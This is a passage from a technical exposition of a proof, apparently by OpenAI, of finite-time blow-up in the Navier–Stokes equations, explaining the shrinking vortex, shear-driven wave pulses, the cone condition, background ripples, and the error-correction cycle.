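Despite these speeds, the core makes only a little over two full turns between τ = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶. Its angular velocity is about τ^(−1−h), which adds up to about 14 radians over that interval. The core turns infinitely many times before the singularity, but at this stage each further tenfold decrease in τ adds only about 0.4 of a turn.

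In its announcement, OpenAI describes the vortex as "increasingly elongated, like spaghetti". The vortex does stretch in the limit, but too slowly for the stretching to be visible in a picture of the flow at any ordinary stage. At τ = 10⁻⁶ in this example, the core's height is only 7% greater than its radius. The ratio of height to radius reaches 2 only at τ = 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, when the radius is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even with h close to its upper limit of 1/100, the ratio would not reach 2 until about τ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

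Setting the constants to 1 hides the possibility that the true core is slender from the beginning. The region where the leading equations hold without any contribution from the waves has a radius of √(8τ/Λ) at the middle plane, where Λ is a large number fixed during the construction. Whatever the constants are, the core's proportions still change only by the factor τ^(−h).

The table illustrates the scaling laws but does not predict the speed of the constructed flow at those times, because the same slow factor also appears in the error. OpenAI proves that the azimuthal speed follows its leading law up to a relative error proportional to τ^(2h). At τ = 10⁻⁶, τ^(2h) is still 0.87, so the corrections may not be small yet.

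In a real liquid, vapour bubbles would probably form before the difference from ordinary viscous scaling became noticeable. Duraiswami considers water that initially circles at 1 metre per second at a radius of 1 centimetre. He estimates that the pressure on the axis would fall low enough for bubbles to form once the core had shrunk to somewhat under a millimetre. By then, the factor τ^(−h) would have reached only about 1.05, even with h = 1/100.

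## Waves that grow on the shear and are damped by viscosity

The waves in the annulus, called pulses, supply the stress, or momentum transport, that the background lacks there. Many short-lived pulses follow one another as the vortex shrinks.

### Adding a wave to the background

Let u_B and p_B be the velocity and pressure of the background, and w and π those of a wave. Since w is incompressible, the wave's advection of itself, (w·∇)w, equals ∇·(w⊗w), where w⊗w is the table of the nine products wᵢwⱼ. Expanding the residual of the combined flow gives the exact identity

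R(u_B + w, p_B + π) = R(u_B, p_B) + L(w, π) + ∇·(w⊗w),

L(w, π) = ∂ₜw + (u_B·∇)w + (w·∇)u_B − Δw + ∇π.

The linear term L is the force that a very weak wave needs to follow the prescribed motion. It vanishes if the wave follows that motion on the background without an applied force. The quadratic term describes the momentum that the wave transports. OpenAI chooses waves for which L nearly vanishes and the average of the quadratic term cancels the singular part of R(u_B, p_B).

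A wave can transport momentum even though its velocity averages to zero. Suppose that along half of a ring around the axis, the fluid moves outwards at speed 1 and circles the axis 2 units faster than the background. Along the other half, it moves inwards at speed 1 and circles 2 units slower. Then w_r and w_θ both average to zero, but their product w_r w_θ is 1 · 2 = 2 on the first half and (−1) · (−2) = 2 on the second. The faster fluid moving outwards and the slower fluid moving inwards both contribute to an outward transport of azimuthal momentum. The wave transports axial momentum in the same way, through the product w_r w_z.

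If the waves carried momentum at the same rate everywhere, they would not change the momentum anywhere. In a uniform plane wave the fluid moves parallel to the crests, so ∇·(w⊗w) is exactly zero at any wave strength. Lei and Ren point to earlier work by Craik and Criminale, who used this cancellation to find exact waves of finite strength on simple background flows. The pulses in the annulus vary in strength with radius, so more momentum arrives at some radii than leaves. If T_θ is the azimuthal part of the stress, the background's azimuthal residual is −r⁻² ∂ᵣ(r² T_θ), apart from a negligible remainder. The main contribution of the waves is +r⁻² ∂ᵣ(r² ⟨w_r w_θ⟩), where the brackets denote an average. The two cancel if ⟨w_r w_θ⟩ = T_θ.

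### How large the waves are

This cancellation determines the speed of the waves. The background's residual has size q^(−3/2−h), like the individual terms in the azimuthal equation, and the annulus is about q^(1/2) wide. The stress is therefore about q^(−3/2−h) · q^(1/2) = q^(−1−h). Since the transport is the square of a velocity, the waves need

speed ≈ q^(−1/2−h/2).

The wavelength follows from the balance between growth and friction. Shear amplifies a wave at a rate comparable to the angular velocity of the background, q^(−1−h). With viscosity one, friction damps a wave at a rate of one over the square of its wavelength, up to a constant. The two rates match if

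wavelength ≈ q^(1/2+h/2).

Both formulas omit constants and powers of the logarithm of q. Lei and Ren write λ for √q, δ for 2h, R for X and Z for η. Their wave frequency λ^(−1−δ/2) is therefore q^(−1/2−h/2), which agrees with this wavelength.

The waves are thus slower than the background, and shorter than the annulus is wide, by the same factor q^(h/2). This factor tends to zero extremely slowly. With h = 0.005, it is 0.97 at q = 10⁻⁶ and reaches 0.1 only at q = 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by viscosity, is a scale-free measure of how far motion outweighs friction. It is about q^(−h) for the background, or 100 at q = 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, but stays near 1 for the waves because the powers of q in their speed and wavelength cancel.

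The proof works only for sufficiently small q. OpenAI gives one sufficient condition for its error estimates that, with h = 0.005, holds only when q is below about 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. At that threshold, the Reynolds number of the background is about 10³⁵. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, since the proof only needs some threshold to exist.

The sizes also show why the waves must nearly satisfy L = 0. Each main term in L has the size of the wave's speed times its growth rate, q^(−3/2−3h/2), which is larger than the force the waves are supposed to cancel. A wave of the right strength would therefore increase the residual if it did not nearly satisfy L = 0.

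### How the shear feeds a pulse

Near any one point a pulse looks like a plane wave, w = W cos φ. The gradient ξ of the phase φ, called the wavevector, is perpendicular to the crests, and its length is 2π divided by the wavelength. To leading order, incompressibility means W·ξ = 0. Let Ω = u_θ/r be the angular velocity of the background and let a prime denote a derivative with respect to r. As the background carries the crests along, the amplitude obeys

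dW_r/dt = 2Ω W_θ − |ξ|² W_r − ξ_r P,

dW_θ/dt = −(2Ω + rΩ′) W_r − |ξ|² W_θ − ξ_θ P,

dW_z/dt = −u_z′ W_r − |ξ|² W_z − ξ_z P.

This is OpenAI's amplitude equation in ordinary units, with viscosity one. The pressure amplitude P takes whatever value keeps W perpendicular to ξ. The |ξ|² terms are the viscous damping and come from differentiating the cosine twice in Δw.

The remaining terms describe what happens to displaced fluid. Fluid that circles faster than its surroundings needs more inward force than the pressure supplies, so it moves outwards. The term 2Ω W_θ represents this effect. As the fluid moves outwards, it tends to keep its angular momentum. The factor 2Ω + rΩ′ equals (r u_θ)′/r, so it is negative if the background's angular momentum decreases outwards. The displaced fluid then has more angular momentum than the fluid around it, so its excess speed grows and it moves outwards faster.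 It also keeps its axial velocity, and the term u_z′ W_r accounts for the resulting difference from the surrounding fluid.

In 1991 Lifschitz and Hameiri, and independently Friedlander and Vishik, developed a technique for studying instability by following the wavevector and direction of motion of a short wave along a given flow. In 2017 Singh and Sridhar found exact solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations made of such waves on a linear shear. Lei and Ren describe the pulses as combining this approach with localisation and control of the errors on a background that varies in space.

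The classical test for centrifugal instability is a special case. Take a flow without axial shear and a wave with horizontal crests, so that ξ is vertical. Then W_z and P are both zero. Leaving viscosity aside, we look for solutions that grow like e^(γt), and the first two equations give

γ² = −2Ω(2Ω + rΩ′) = −r⁻³ d/dr (r u_θ)².

The wave grows if the right-hand side is positive, which happens when the magnitude of the angular momentum decreases outwards. This is Rayleigh's criterion, which requires a > 2 if Ω is proportional to r^(−a). For a = 3 the growth rate is √2 Ω, so the wave's amplitude grows by a factor of about four for each radian the fluid turns. Viscosity subtracts |ξ|² from this rate.

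With axial shear, the wave can grow even where Rayleigh's criterion fails. Define a = −rΩ′/Ω and b = u_z′/Ω, so that the shear of the background is the vector (rΩ′, u_z′) = Ω(−a, b) in the azimuthal and axial directions. Choose ξ perpendicular both to this vector and to the radial direction. The fluid in the wave can then move only radially, at speed x, and along the shear, at speed y. Writing c = a/√(a² + b²), the amplitude equations without viscosity become

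dx/dt = −2Ωc y,  dy/dt = (2Ωc − Ω√(a² + b²)) x,

and the growth rate satisfies

γ² = 2aΩ² (1 − 2a/(a² + b²)).

The wave can grow if a > 0 and a² + b² > 2a. With b = 0, the condition reduces to a > 2. For a = 1.5, the flow is stable by Rayleigh's criterion when there is no axial shear (b = 0), but with b = 2 the wave grows at a rate of 1.25 Ω.

OpenAI writes the condition as v_s > 2, where v_s = a + b²/a. For a flow whose angular velocity decreases outwards, this means (u_z′)² + Ω′(r u_θ)′ > 0. Lei and Ren note that, for a vortex column with the same profile at every height, the condition is equivalent to Leibovich and Stewartson's sufficient condition for instability. Where rotation alone is too weak to meet the condition, the core's upward drift supplies the axial shear.

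The proof requires v_s > 2 throughout the annulus, which a smooth background may not satisfy. On one of Duraiswami's approximate profiles, the shear could make pulses grow in only 47% of the annulus. In that part, the median growth was a factor of about 11 per radian before damping. OpenAI supplies the missing shear by adding fine radial ripples to the background, which hardly change the velocity but substantially change its gradient.

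Multiplying the amplitude equations by W gives the energy balance of a pulse:

½ d|W|²/dt = −W_r (rΩ′ W_θ + u_z′ W_z) − |ξ|² |W|².

The pressure term vanishes because W is perpendicular to ξ, and the terms containing Ω without a derivative cancel. The remaining products, W_r W_θ and W_r W_z, also transport momentum. A pulse gains energy only if it carries momentum down the velocity gradient, which limits the stresses that pulses can supply.

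### From seed to decay

With a fixed wavevector, a pulse whose growth outweighed damping would keep growing. The shear prevents this by tilting the crests. Fluid at different radii carries the crests along at different speeds, which changes the radial part of the wavevector at the rate

dξ_r/dt = −(rΩ′ ξ_θ + u_z′ ξ_z).

The azimuthal and axial components of ξ stay almost constant. If they were exactly perpendicular to the shear, the right-hand side would be zero. OpenAI chooses them slightly off perpendicular so that the crests tilt slowly. Let s be |ξ_r| divided by the combined length of the other two components. Over the time allotted to a pulse, s increases steadily from s₀/2 to 3s₀/2, where s₀ is fixed, so the radial wavelength falls to a third of its initial value.

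Tilting weakens the growth and strengthens the damping. The fluid moves parallel to the crests, so once the crests tilt, the fluid can no longer move straight outwards, and the growth rate falls to γ/√(1 + s²). The damping rate is proportional to |ξ|², which increases in proportion to 1 + s². OpenAI sets the initial wavelength so that the two rates are equal halfway through. For s₀ = 1, the rates as multiples of γ are as follows.

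| Stage | s | Growth | Damping | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.442 | +0.452 |
| Midpoint | 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 |
| End | 1.5 | 0.555 | 1.149 | −0.594 |

The strength of a pulse follows roughly a bell curve in time. With q = 2⁻ⁿ, the allotted time is about n² q^(1+h), during which the background turns through an angle of order n² radians. The pulse is strong only in the middle of this time, while the background turns through about n radians. At either end, its amplitude is smaller than at the peak by a factor of about e^(−cn²), for some positive constant c. As n grows, the amplitude at the ends therefore becomes smaller than any fixed power q^N = 2^(−Nn).

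This allows a smooth force to start the pulses. A solution of the amplitude equation never becomes exactly zero, so OpenAI multiplies it by a smooth switch. The switch is zero in the first and last sixths of the allotted time and one in the middle 40%. While the switch rises, a small external force creates the wave, and while it falls, another small force removes what is left. Both forces and all their derivatives approach zero at the singular point faster than any power of q.

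*Cascade mechanisms for Navier-Stokes blow-up* (2026) compares this process with dyadic models, which reduce a flow to a chain of ever smaller length scales. One kind of interaction in these models resembles the shrinking of the vortex, and another, named after Obukhov, resembles the growth of the pulses, whose stress helps sustain the core. The paper acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Dyadic models leave out the spatial structure of the flow, and the one the paper studies has no external force, whereas OpenAI's flow relies on a force to create the pulses.

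### Keeping the fluid incompressible

The condition W·ξ = 0 makes a wave exactly incompressible only if W and ξ are constant. In a pulse both vary, and the wave has to fade to zero at its edges, so W cos φ has a small divergence. OpenAI therefore obtains each pulse as the curl of another field:

w = ∇×A,  A = −(ξ×W)/|ξ|² · sin φ.

The divergence of a curl is always zero, so w is exactly incompressible. As with the cutoffs that confine the whole flow, the switches and spatial cutoffs multiply A, not w. When the derivative in the curl acts on sin φ, it produces −ξ×(ξ×W)/|ξ|² · cos φ, which equals W cos φ because W is perpendicular to ξ. When the derivative acts on the slowly varying factor in front, it produces an extra velocity that is smaller by a factor of about q^(h/2). This extra velocity stays in the flow, and later corrections deal with its effect on the residual.

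### Keeping the pulses apart

Each pulse uses a single wavevector, chosen for the shear at one point, so it works only where the shear hardly varies. OpenAI divides the annulus at scale q = 2⁻ⁿ into boxes in r, z and t whose sides are about n⁻⁶ times the scales of the flow. Each box contains many pulses in succession, from two families whose crests tilt in opposite directions. Each pulse extends all the way around the axis and completes a whole number of oscillations, so its velocity components average to zero around each ring.

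Neighbouring boxes have to overlap so that the waves can fade smoothly from one to the next. If two pulses w₁ and w₂ were present at the same point, the quadratic term would contain the cross products w₁⊗w₂ and w₂⊗w₁, which would transport momentum that nobody had planned for. OpenAI prevents this with an auxiliary torus, a unit square whose opposite sides are joined. To each radius and time it assigns a point on the square,

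Y(r, t) = t (√2 − 1, 1) + r^d (1, 1 − √2),

keeping only the fractional part of each coordinate. The exponent d is about 1.13. As time passes, Y moves along a line of irrational slope, which never closes up and covers the square evenly.

Each family in each box has its own small rectangle on the square, and its pulses are nonzero only where Y lies in that rectangle. If overlapping boxes use disjoint rectangles, at most one pulse is nonzero at any point, so all the cross products are exactly zero. Finitely many rectangle positions are enough because each box overlaps only a limited number of others. This is like colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

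The pulses must also become shorter as q decreases. OpenAI therefore multiplies Y several times by the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 5) before checking whether it lies in a rectangle. The matrix has whole-number entries, so the result still makes sense on the square with joined sides. Each multiplication makes the point move 4 + √2 (about 5.4) times as fast in time, but vary only 4 − √2 (about 2.6) times as fast with radius. The power r^d compensates for most of the radial stretching. Pulses can therefore switch on and off quickly without developing steep radial edges, which would create large errors. The number of multiplications increases as q falls, so that the time spent in a rectangle matches the time allotted to a pulse. Lei and Ren show that this number differs by at most two between overlapping boxes, so the rectangles only have to be chosen to avoid finitely many coincidences.

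The stress that the waves supply is an average around the ring and over the whole torus. A pulse is near its peak for only about 1/n of its allotted time, so its squared amplitude must be about n times the size of the stress. This accounts for one of the logarithmic factors missing from the formula for the speed. At any moment the transport differs from the average, and the later corrections must also handle this rapidly changing difference.

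## Matching the waves to the missing momentum transport

At each point of the annulus, the stress has two components, T_θ and T_z, which are the outward transports of azimuthal and axial momentum that the pulses must supply. If we could freely choose the line along which the fluid oscillates, a wave could supply any pair. Oscillation along a line with radial, azimuthal and axial components (1, T_θ, T_z) would make the averages of w_r w_θ and w_r w_z proportional to T_θ and T_z. But in a pulse the background shear fixes this line, so pulses can produce only some stresses.

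### The directions a pulse can reach

To gain energy, a pulse must carry momentum down the gradient given by the shear (rΩ′, u_z′). The amount it carries depends on the shear strength v_s = a + b²/a, where a = −rΩ′/Ω and b = u_z′/Ω as before. If the crests are not tilted, the fluid in the growing solution of the amplitude equation moves down the gradient at speed √((v_s − 2)/2) for each unit of outward speed.

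The fluid has to move parallel to the crests, so when the crests have tilt s, fluid that moves outwards at speed 1 also moves across the shear at speed s, towards the side set by the direction of the tilt. The speed down the gradient rises to √((v_s − 2)/2) · √(1 + s²). A pulse is strong only around the middle of its life, when s = s₀, so its average transport has nearly the same direction as its transport at that moment. At scale q = 2⁻ⁿ, the two directions differ by an amount of order 1/n.

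The two families lean in opposite directions, so per unit of squared outward speed their transports v₁ and v₂ have the same component down the gradient and opposite components across it:

down the gradient: √((v_s − 2)/2) · √(1 + s₀²),  across it: +s₀ for v₁ and −s₀ for v₂.

Multiplying the velocity of a pulse by A multiplies its transport by A², and because different pulses never overlap, their transports add. The two families together produce

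T = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are squared amplitudes and so cannot be negative. These combinations fill a wedge between v₁ and v₂. OpenAI calls it a cone and requires both coefficients to be positive wherever the stress is nonzero.

A larger tilt widens the wedge, but only up to a limit. The ratio of the sideways component to the other component is √(2/(v_s − 2)) · s₀/√(1 + s₀²), which stays below √(2/(v_s − 2)) because the last factor is always less than 1.

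### The cone condition

Write t_s = u_z′/(rΩ′) for the direction of the shear. Since the angular velocity decreases outwards in the annulus, the vector (1, t_s) points down the gradient. A suitable tilt exists exactly when v_s > 2 and

T_θ + t_s T_z > 0,

(v_s − 2)(T_z − t_s T_θ)² < 2(T_θ + t_s T_z)².

These two inequalities are the cone condition. The combination T_θ + t_s T_z measures the stress down the gradient, and T_z − t_s T_θ measures the stress across it. The first inequality restates the energy requirement, and the second is the limit on the stress across the gradient. Only the direction of the stress matters, because stronger pulses can always supply a larger stress in the same direction.

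When there is no axial shear, t_s = 0 and the condition simplifies to the two inequalities T_θ > 0 and (v_s − 2)T_z² < 2T_θ².

| Shear strength v_s | Largest possible \|T_z\| | Angle on either side of the T_θ direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 T_θ | 63° |
| 4 | T_θ | 45° |
| 10 | ½ T_θ | 27° |

The entries in the middle column are limits that the pulses can approach but not reach. As v_s falls towards 2, the cone widens towards a half-plane, but the growth rate of the pulses falls towards zero. Strong shear makes the pulses grow quickly but restricts them to a narrow range of directions.

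If v_s = 4 and s₀ = 0.75, then v₁ = (1.25, 0.75) and v₂ = (1.25, −0.75). The stress (5, 1.5) equals 3v₁ + v₂, so the first family needs √3 times the amplitude of the second. The stress (5, 4) would need c₂ ≈ −0.67, which no real amplitude can give. Tilting the crests further, to s₀ = 2.4, makes both coefficients positive, at about 1.79 and 0.13. The stress (5, 6) lies outside the cone, so no tilt can produce it.

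Axial shear rotates the whole cone. For the flow with a = 1.5 and b = 2 in the previous section, t_s is −4/3 and v_s is about 4.2. The centre of the cone lies 53° from the T_θ direction and the cone extends 44° to either side, so the T_θ direction is outside it. Pulses on this background therefore cannot supply a purely azimuthal stress, because any azimuthal momentum they carry outwards comes with some axial momentum carried inwards.

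OpenAI fixes one value of s₀ for the whole annulus. This works because the stress stays inside the cone by a uniform margin, even at the edges of the annulus, where the stress itself goes to zero. The margin also absorbs the error of order 1/n and the small variation of the shear within each box.

The amplitudes must also be smooth at the edges, where c₁ and c₂ vanish. They are square roots of c₁ and c₂, and the square root of a smooth function need not be smooth where the function vanishes. For example, the square root of y² is |y|, which has a kink at zero. OpenAI makes the stress fade like e^(−c/y²), where y is the logarithmic distance from the edge and c is a positive constant. Its square root, e^(−c/(2y²)), is smooth and vanishes at the edge with all its derivatives. The direction of the stress tends to the centre of the cone at both edges.

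Only this first matching requires positive coefficients. Lei and Ren explain that later corrections to the stress may point in any direction. Changing an amplitude from A to A + δ changes its square by 2Aδ + δ². If A is positive and δ is small, this change has the same sign as δ, so the existing pulses can supply slightly more or less in each direction.

### Too little shear, and too much

The stress is not independent of the shear, because friction also carries momentum down the gradient. With viscosity one, the outward transport by friction is Ω(a, −b). Let Ωp be the total transport that the acceleration, advection and pressure of the background require. The pulses must supply the difference,

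T = Ω(p − (a, −b)).

Write P = p_θ + t_s p_z and J = p_z − t_s p_θ for the two combinations of p that correspond to those in the cone condition. OpenAI shows that, for v_s > 2, the condition is equivalent to

P > v_s and (v_s − 2)J² < 2(P − v_s)².

For given P and J, the shear strength must therefore lie within a range. With P = 6 and J = 2, the range runs from 2 to 4, and at v_s = 4 both sides of the second inequality equal 8. Shear below this range is too weak to sustain the pulses. Above it, friction carries so much of the momentum that the remainder points too far sideways to lie in the pulses' cone, which is also narrower at higher shear.

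The background fails this test in places because v_s is too small. Where the flow leaves the core, v_s is well above 2, and in Lei and Ren's version it is at least 2.5. Farther out, a long stretch connects the vortex to the outer part of the annulus. Over much of it, the azimuthal velocity rises like r^(1/5) and the axial velocity does not depend on radius. The angular velocity then falls like r^(−4/5), so v_s is only 0.8 and no pulse can grow. On this stretch, OpenAI at first requires only P > 2 and the upper end of the window. Dropping the lower end allows the proof to join pieces of flow whose velocities rise and fall at different rates.

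### Ripples that change the slope but not the flow

To supply the missing shear, OpenAI uses the fact that a small function can have a large slope. The function sin(Ny)/N never exceeds 1/N, but its slope, cos(Ny), takes values up to 1 however large N is. The construction adds ripples of this kind to the rotation profile E and the axial profile U:

E_N = E · exp(𝒜/N),  U_N = U + ℬ/N.

Here 𝒜 and ℬ are periodic functions of N log X that also vary slowly with X and η. Both profiles change by about 1/N, while a and b change by amounts that do not shrink as N grows.

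The ripples must average to zero, because a slope with a nonzero average would add up to a large change in the velocity. So the rippled values of a and b must have the original values as their mean, while still satisfying v_s > 2 at every point. The inequality v_s > 2 means a² + b² > 2a, which describes the outside of a circle of radius 1 centred on (1, 0). Both requirements can be met because the mean of several points outside a circle can lie inside it.

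Suppose the original values are a = 0.8 and b = 0. Keep a fixed and let b alternate between 1 and −1, for equal lengths of log X. The mean is unchanged, but v_s is now 0.8 + 1/0.8 = 2.05 at every point. If p = (6, 0), the two sides of the remaining inequality are about 2.8 and 31, so the cone condition holds easily. If the ripples were larger, with b alternating between 2 and −2, v_s would be 5.8 and the inequality would fail badly. OpenAI therefore raises v_s only slightly above 2, where the cone is nearly a half-plane and still contains the stress as the shear swings from side to side.

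With N = 1000, this alternation makes the axial velocity rise and fall by only 0.025% of the azimuthal velocity. The axial shear, which was zero, now swings between Ω and −Ω.

The real ripples must be smooth, so the values of (a, b) move around a closed loop. Along the loop, the ratio t = −b/a varies while v_s can stay constant. If t has mean t_s and variance (v − v_s)/a, where v is the new shear strength, then a loop with more of its length at large values of t has the required mean. In the example, the variance is (2.05 − 0.8)/0.8 = 1.25², which agrees with t alternating between −1.25 and 1.25.

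The quantity P = p_θ + t p_z must also stay above 2 as t varies. If p_z is large, a symmetric oscillation of t with the required variance could push P too low. OpenAI uses a lopsided oscillation, built from an exponential of a sine, in which t moves far only in the direction that raises P. Lei and Ren instead use the Poisson kernel, a standard positive periodic function whose variance has an explicit formula.

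All of this assumes that p hardly changes when the ripples are added. This holds because p depends on the velocities, their variation with height and a few integrals over radius, but not on their radial derivatives. The ripples have the same phase at every height, so differentiating along η does not produce a factor of N. The friction force on the ripples, however, involves a second derivative in radius and grows like N. This growth is harmless because the pulses match the transport at every radius and N is a fixed number.

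OpenAI chooses N last among the constants for the leading profile, before taking any limit q → 0. The ripples are therefore part of the vortex's fixed shape and shrink with it, whereas the pulses become finer relative to the vortex as q decreases. How large N must be depends on all the earlier choices. Lei and Ren give an explicit sufficient value, and their conditions on the constants make it larger than 10^26,000. Much of this size comes from crude bounds over an enormous region. In their version, the outer edge of the annulus is more than 10^600 times as far from the axis as the inner edge. A more efficient construction could presumably use far smaller numbers, but the theorem requires only one finite N.

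### Restoring the integrals

The flow outside any given radius depends on the flow inside it through five integrals, which add up quantities such as the axial flow and the angular momentum from the axis outwards. The ripples change these integrals by a small error of about 1/N. If this error were not corrected, the stress would extend beyond the outer edge of the annulus, where there are no pulses to supply it. Its azimuthal part would be proportional to 1/r² there, and its axial part to 1/r.

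OpenAI corrects the integrals in a short interval of radius reserved for the purpose. There the axial velocity is zero and E is proportional to X^(−1/2−μ), for a small positive constant μ. The correction adds two smooth bumps to the axial profile and three to the rotation profile. At each height, the five bump heights have to cancel five errors, which gives five equations of the form

Bc + Q(c, c) = d.

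Here c lists the bump heights, d lists the errors with their signs reversed, B is a matrix, and Q collects the quadratic terms, which arise because three of the integrals contain products of velocities.

The matrix B is invertible. Its entries are integrals of the bumps multiplied by powers of X, with exponents 0 and −μ for the two axial bumps and 1/2, −1/2 − μ and −3/2 − μ for the three rotational bumps. The rotational bumps do not overlap. If their part of the matrix were not invertible, some nonzero combination of the three powers would integrate to zero against every rotational bump, so it would have a zero inside each of the three intervals. But a nonzero combination of three different powers has at most two positive zeros. The same argument covers the axial bumps, because a nonzero combination of two different powers has at most one positive zero.

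Since d is about 1/N, the quadratic terms are much smaller than the linear ones for large N, and repeated substitution converges to a solution with bump heights of about 1/N. The bumps are wide compared with the ripples, so their slopes are also about 1/N and the cone condition still holds. As Lei and Ren point out, the powers 0 and −μ become indistinguishable as μ tends to zero, so the inverse matrix grows like 1/μ and N has to be larger.

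Beyond the correction interval, all five integrals and both velocity profiles are unchanged, so the pressure, radial velocity and stress are too. This completes the proof of OpenAI's Theorem 4.6, which provides the leading profile for the rest of the argument. The profile is smooth at the axis, and the stress is zero in the core and the exterior. Everywhere between them, the stress is nonzero and satisfies the cone condition with a fixed margin.

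### The relation to convex integration

The central idea of convex integration is to cancel an error with the average effect of fast oscillations. Mathematicians have used the technique since the late 2000s to build irregular solutions of the fluid equations. One starts with a velocity that solves the equations except for an error term, the divergence of some stress. One then adds an oscillation w, chosen so that the average of w⊗w cancels that stress. This leaves a smaller error, and one repeats the step with a much finer oscillation. The velocities converge to a weak solution. In 2017 Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi applied this method to the Euler equations, using oscillations made of narrow jets in separate tubes. In 2019 Tristan Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol used it to show that weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with finite energy are not unique.

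Like convex integration constructions, the pulses use quadratic cancellation and keep different oscillations apart so that their products vanish. Squared amplitudes are positive in both settings, but this hardly restricts convex integration, which can add a large multiple of the identity matrix to the target to make it positive definite and let the pressure absorb the addition. That would not help in the annulus, because a multiple of the identity does not change the products w_r w_θ and w_r w_z.

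The larger difference is in the wave's linear term L. Convex integration lets one choose the shape of the oscillation freely, without requiring it to evolve as a real disturbance of the background would. The resulting errors only have to be small on average, and a high enough frequency makes most of them small enough. The error from friction is an exception, because friction is strongest on fine oscillations. Buckmaster and Vicol control this error by concentrating the oscillations in a small part of space.

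OpenAI's proof needs a residual whose derivatives all stay bounded, so making the residual small on average is not enough. The pulses must nearly satisfy L = 0, which imposes the cone condition. Lei and Ren describe the cone as recording the constraint that the background's linear dynamics place on the oscillations. The pulses are concentrated in time because they grow on the shear and are then damped by viscosity, whereas some convex integration schemes prescribe short bursts.

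Convex integration adds ever finer oscillations at the same place and time, and its limit is generally too rough to differentiate. In the shrinking vortex, the corrections to the stress reuse the phases of the original pulses, and the wavelengths tend to zero only at the singular point, so the flow stays smooth until t = 1.

The ripples in the background are closer to the original form of convex integration, which Mikhail Gromov developed in the 1970s for problems in geometry. His method also takes a loop of permitted slopes with a prescribed mean and integrates it at high frequency to get a function close to the starting function. OpenAI performs this step only once, at a finite frequency, so the rippled profile stays smooth.

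## Removing the remaining error and making the force smooth

Once the first pulses match the leading stress, the momentum budget of the annulus balances on average, but balancing it at every point and moment still requires a very large force. This is because the square of a wave has a constant part and a part that oscillates at twice the frequency, as in cos²φ = ½ + ½ cos 2φ. The constant part supplies the stress, while the oscillating part acts as a new force. In OpenAI's estimates, this oscillating error is about as large as the residual that the pulses cancel on average, and both grow like q^(−3/2−h).

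Even a force that tended to zero might not be smooth enough for the prize problem, which requires derivatives of every order. Each derivative of a fine oscillation divides its size by the scale of the oscillation. For the pulses, a derivative in space multiplies the size by about q^(−1/2−h/2) and a derivative in time by about q^(−1−3h/2). If h = 1/200 and the remaining error had size q¹⁰ and varied as quickly as the pulses, its first nine time derivatives would tend to zero at the singularity, but the tenth would grow without bound, and any other fixed power of q would fail in the same way at some order.

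### Flat functions

The standard example of a function that vanishes faster than every power of x as x → 0 is e^(−1/x) for x > 0, extended by zero for x ≤ 0. For x > 0, each derivative is e^(−1/x) times a polynomial in 1/x. This product tends to zero as x → 0, so the extended function is smooth at 0. At x = 0.01 the function is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, far smaller than x¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. At x = 0.1 it is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than x¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. The bound e^(−1/x) ≤ Cx¹⁰ therefore needs a large constant to hold for all x > 0, with C about 454,000. Higher powers need larger constants.

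The residual is flat if it behaves like this in q. For every derivative ∂ in space and time and every power N, there must be a constant C with

|∂R(u, p)| ≤ C q^N near the singular point.

The constant may depend on the derivative and on N. A flat force and all its derivatives tend to zero at the singular point, so they have the limits that smoothness requires. The force can still be nonzero at every nearby point, which would be impossible if it equaled its Taylor series, because the Taylor series of a flat function is zero.

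Some parts of the residual are already flat, such as the small forces that switch the pulses on and off. OpenAI corrects only the rest.

### Restoring the terms left out of the vortex

To restore the friction along the axis and the radial terms that the leading flow omits, OpenAI adds axisymmetric corrections in powers of q^(2h):

u_θ = q^(−1/2−h) (E + q^(2h) E₁ + q^(4h) E₂ + …).

The axial velocity, the radial velocity and the pressure have similar series. At each order, the friction along the axis from the previous order becomes a known force. The neglected radial terms enter the pressure in the same way. For the first correction, the pressure equation is

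∂Π₁/∂X = E E₁/X − Ω₀/(2X),

where Ω₀ collects the radial acceleration and friction of the leading flow. The unknown E₁ appears only to the first power. This holds at every order, so after the nonlinear problem for the leading profile, only linear problems remain.

Near the axis, these linear equations must hold without any contribution from the waves. OpenAI solves them by integrating outwards from the axis, substituting the result into the equations and integrating again. After k rounds, the repeated integrals contribute a factor of about 1/k!. But the equations also contain derivatives with respect to the scaled height η, and taking k of these in succession can produce growth of about k!. The solution might then exist only on a short range of radii, which could shrink to nothing over successive orders.

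The structure of the equations prevents this, because two height derivatives never act in succession. At most about half of the k rounds therefore contain one. The derivatives then grow like (k/2)^(k/2), up to factors of the form C^k, and the factor 1/k! more than offsets this growth on an interval of any length. For k = 20, (k/2)^(k/2) is 10¹⁰ and k! is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The argument also relies on the leading profile being analytic in η near the axis, meaning that it equals its Taylor series there.

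Farther out, each correction fades to zero, and five smooth bumps restore the integrals over radius so that the correction's stress stays inside the annulus. The bumps must satisfy the same kind of equations used earlier to correct for the ripples, but here the equations are linear, so they have a solution however large the errors are.

If the series stops after N corrections, the remaining error, apart from the stress in the annulus, is of order q^(2h(N+1)), not counting losses from taking derivatives. With h = 1/200, gaining one full power of q takes 100 terms. The stress now has its own series, whose higher terms OpenAI leaves to the correction cycle.

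### The correction cycle

The first pulses leave an error with several parts. One part oscillates around the ring. Another is constant around the ring but varies over the auxiliary torus, the square with opposite sides joined that determines when pulses switch on and off. A third part remains after averaging over both the ring and the torus. In addition, some integrals across the annulus should be zero but are not. OpenAI corrects all of these in a fixed order, recomputes the complete residual after each step, and then repeats the sequence.

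New waves remove the oscillating error. Each new wave has the phase of an existing pulse, or a whole-number multiple of it, and its amplitude obeys the same equation as before, with the error as a driving force. The wave starts from zero. Shear amplifies the error's contribution and viscosity later damps it, so the new wave stays within the same bell curve in time as the pulse that caused the error. Later cycles produce waves of higher frequency, but a wave with m times the frequency has m² times the damping, so it is no harder to control. Lei and Ren call these waves "forced pulses" and the original ones "primary pulses".

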